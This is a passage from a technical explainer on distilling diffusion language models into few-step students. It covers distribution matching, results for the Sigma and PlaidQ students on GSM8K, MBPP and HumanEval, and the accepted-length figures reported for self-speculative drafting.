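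1. The student generates from pure noise with the large steps it will use later, and stops after a random number of them. Each step takes the clean estimate and adds fresh noise to it, as Diffusion-LM's sampler does.
2. The student makes one more clean estimate from the state it has reached. The training procedure adds noise to this estimate, at a random level between the current step's and the next one's.
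3. Two further copies of the teacher denoise the result. One, the reference network, learns from the teacher's texts. The other, the auxiliary network, learns from the student's current output.
4. The student's estimate moves in the direction of the reference prediction minus the auxiliary prediction.

Suppose the student writes "hot" too often. For a noisy vector midway between "hot" and "cold", the reference network might give each word 50%, while the auxiliary network gives "hot" 80%. With the embeddings from the kettle example, these predictions become (0.70, 0.70) and (0.64, 0.76). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.06, −0.06), which points from "hot" towards "cold", so the update makes "cold" more likely. Once the student's texts have the same distribution as the teacher's, ideal versions of the two networks make the same predictions for every noisy vector, and the updates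 stop. The student's output keeps changing during training, so the auxiliary network gets four updates for each update of the student.

| Steps per block | Sigma-3B, average | Student, average | Student, GSM8K | Student, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 39.78 | 74.42 | 20.78 |
| 4 | 22.01 | 56.94 | 82.23 | 40.62 |
| 8 | 50.81 | 61.77 | 84.62 | 49.04 |
| 16 | 60.52 | 63.37 | 83.42 | 52.08 |

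At four steps, the student's average score is more than two and a half times Sigma's, and the student needs no guidance or score temperature. Most of the remaining gap to Sigma's best 256-step sampler is in code. The four-step student is about three points below that sampler's 85.57 on GSM8K, but 17 points below its 58.00 on MBPP. According to the paper's main text, the eight-step student is within 3% of the 256-step sampler on MBPP, but the paper's full results show a gap of nine points.

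Peng and colleagues distilled PlaidQ, a 0.7-billion-parameter code model built by applying the Plaid recipe to a pretrained Qwen model. They trained a separate student for each number of steps and measured pass@10, the percentage of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model | HumanEval, pass@10 | MBPP+, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| PlaidQ, 4 steps | 7.90 | 7.91 |
| Student, 4 steps | 15.85 | 30.94 |
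| Student, 8 steps | 23.19 | 33.56 |
| Student, 16 steps | 31.78 | 40.49 |
| PlaidQ, best of 128 to 512 steps, no guidance | 28.57 | 35.21 |
| PlaidQ with guidance | 39.87 | 44.79 |

Peng and colleagues emphasize that the 16-step student beats its teacher at up to 512 steps, but it does so only when the teacher runs without guidance. With guidance, PlaidQ is still well ahead, though it makes two predictions at each step.

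### When the first estimate is one definite text

An ideal denoiser averages over the possible texts, so in the drinks example its first preview reads "hot coffee" whatever the random seed.

Distribution matching instead trains a one-step student to reproduce the distribution of real texts. Le Van Kiem and colleagues prove that, if all token embeddings are distinct and have the same length, the loss is zero only when the student's outputs have exactly that distribution. A real text has one definite token at each position, so a perfect student must give a single token 100% probability at every position rather than blend the three drinks. It would return "hot tea" for 40% of noise samples, "iced coffee" for 30% and "cold coffee" for 30%, each time with certainty.

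The 40% is then a frequency across seeds and cannot be read from a single preview. A probability of 99% for "hot" in a student's preview means that this particular noise leads to a text containing "hot", not that the prompt makes a hot drink likely. Seeing what else the student might have written requires running it again with different noise. Sigma's student does vary with the noise, and its four-step answers were about as diverse as those of the 256-step teacher.

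A definite estimate can still change. A student that runs for several steps keeps only its estimate from each step and adds fresh noise to it before the next. If that noise is strong, it may remove all evidence that the text was "hot tea", and the next step can return "iced coffee" with equal certainty. The calibration of an ideal denoiser therefore does not carry over to students.

Real students only approximate the ideal, and the training method affects how closely. Le Van Kiem and colleagues distilled LangFlow in two ways. In Simplex-DMD, the student outputs a list of token probabilities, and the loss applies to that list, so it directly discourages blends. In Reinforce-DMD, training draws one token at each position from the student's probabilities, and a penalty keeps those probabilities close to the teacher's, so the student's estimates should stay nearer to averages. With four calls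 and equal vocabulary diversity, generative perplexity was 45.6 for Simplex-DMD, 317 for the teacher and 556 for Reinforce-DMD. With 256 calls, Reinforce-DMD reached 14.9, better than the teacher's 21.3. This is consistent with averages needing many calls to turn into a coherent text, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

More calls can also make a student model's text worse. At 256 calls, Simplex-DMD's perplexity fell to 2.51, but its vocabulary was far less varied, with an entropy of 3.31 nats compared with 5.44 at four calls.

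For single-step generation, Peng and colleagues found distribution matching too weak, so they gave the student a specific target. The teacher runs its full sampler from a noise sample, and the student learns to predict the finished text from the same noise, using a cross-entropy loss. If the teacher's sampler is deterministic, an ideal student's first estimate would be exactly the teacher's finished text.

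The trained student falls far short of this. It solves 7.07% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, compared with 0.09% for one step of the undistilled model and 19.02% for PlaidQ in 128 steps. These scores count working programs, so they don't show how often the student writes the same program as the teacher would, and two correct programs can have few tokens in common. Where a small change in the noise leads the teacher to a different program, the student may blend the two.

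### Drafting 32 tokens with one call

Sigma can use its first estimate as a draft because the same network can also run autoregressively to check it. This is called self-speculative decoding. In each round, one denoiser call turns pure noise into a draft of 32 tokens. One autoregressive pass then finds the token the model would have chosen at each position, given everything before it. The model keeps the draft up to the first disagreement and adds one autoregressive token.

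Suppose the draft begins "The kettle is the on the" and the autoregressive model would choose "The kettle is hot". The first three tokens match, so the round produces those three plus "hot". The rest of the draft is discarded, including any later words that would have been right. Apart from rare numerical near-ties, the finished text is the one ordinary autoregressive decoding would have produced, so a bad draft slows generation without changing the output.

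Yang and colleagues report the average number of draft tokens accepted per round, leaving out prompts where the output looped or reached the length limit.

| Model that drafts | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-3B | 7.55 | 4.92 | 7.24 |
| Student, 3B | 9.21 | 5.90 | 8.36 |
| Student trained for acceptance, 3B | 9.68 | 6.25 | 8.85 |
| Sigma-8B | 8.80 | 6.60 | 7.96 |
| Student, 8B | 10.75 | 7.12 | 9.56 |
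| Student trained for acceptance, 8B | 11.68 | 7.33 | 10.33 |

The students in this table may not be the ones that produced the accuracy scores above. The paper describes training the drafting students without self-conditioning, but elsewhere calls self-conditioning essential to the students' quality.

The best 8B version decodes GSM8K answers 4.2 times as fast as its own autoregressive mode, and HumanEval answers 2.7 times as fast. More denoiser calls per draft increased the accepted length, but not enough to offset the time the extra calls took.

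The accepted length depends on where the first disagreement falls and does not measure the quality of the tokens after it. An accepted length of 7.55 therefore does not mean that only 24% of the 32 tokens were right. If each token had an 88.5% chance of matching once all the earlier ones had matched, the average would also be about 7.5.

For the undistilled models, the numbers also reveal little about denoising, because the drafts come from pure noise.

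The students' longer accepted lengths need explaining, because a definite draft is not automatically better. In the drinks example, the autoregressive choice is "hot tea", so the undistilled draft, "hot coffee", always has one token accepted. A student that returned each drink at its natural frequency would have two tokens accepted 40% of the time and none otherwise, an average of only 0.8. But Sigma's student learned from a guided and sharpened teacher, which favors the most likely texts. If sharpening raised the frequency of "hot tea" to 80%, the average would be 1.6.

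All these lengths measure agreement with the autoregressive output, which can differ from the text the diffusion sampler would have written. Sigma-3B solves 81.2% of GSM8K problems autoregressively and 85.57% with 256 diffusion steps, so the two modes give different answers to at least some problems. The check can therefore reject a word that the diffusion run would have kept, or accept one that it would have replaced. For the students trained for acceptance, part of the training pushes the one-call draft towards the autoregressive choices, so their longer accepted lengths are not evidence that their drafts better predict the diffusion output.

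Testing how well the draft previews the finished block would require continuing the diffusion run from the same noise and counting the positions where the two match. Finished blocks from other seeds would again serve as the baseline.
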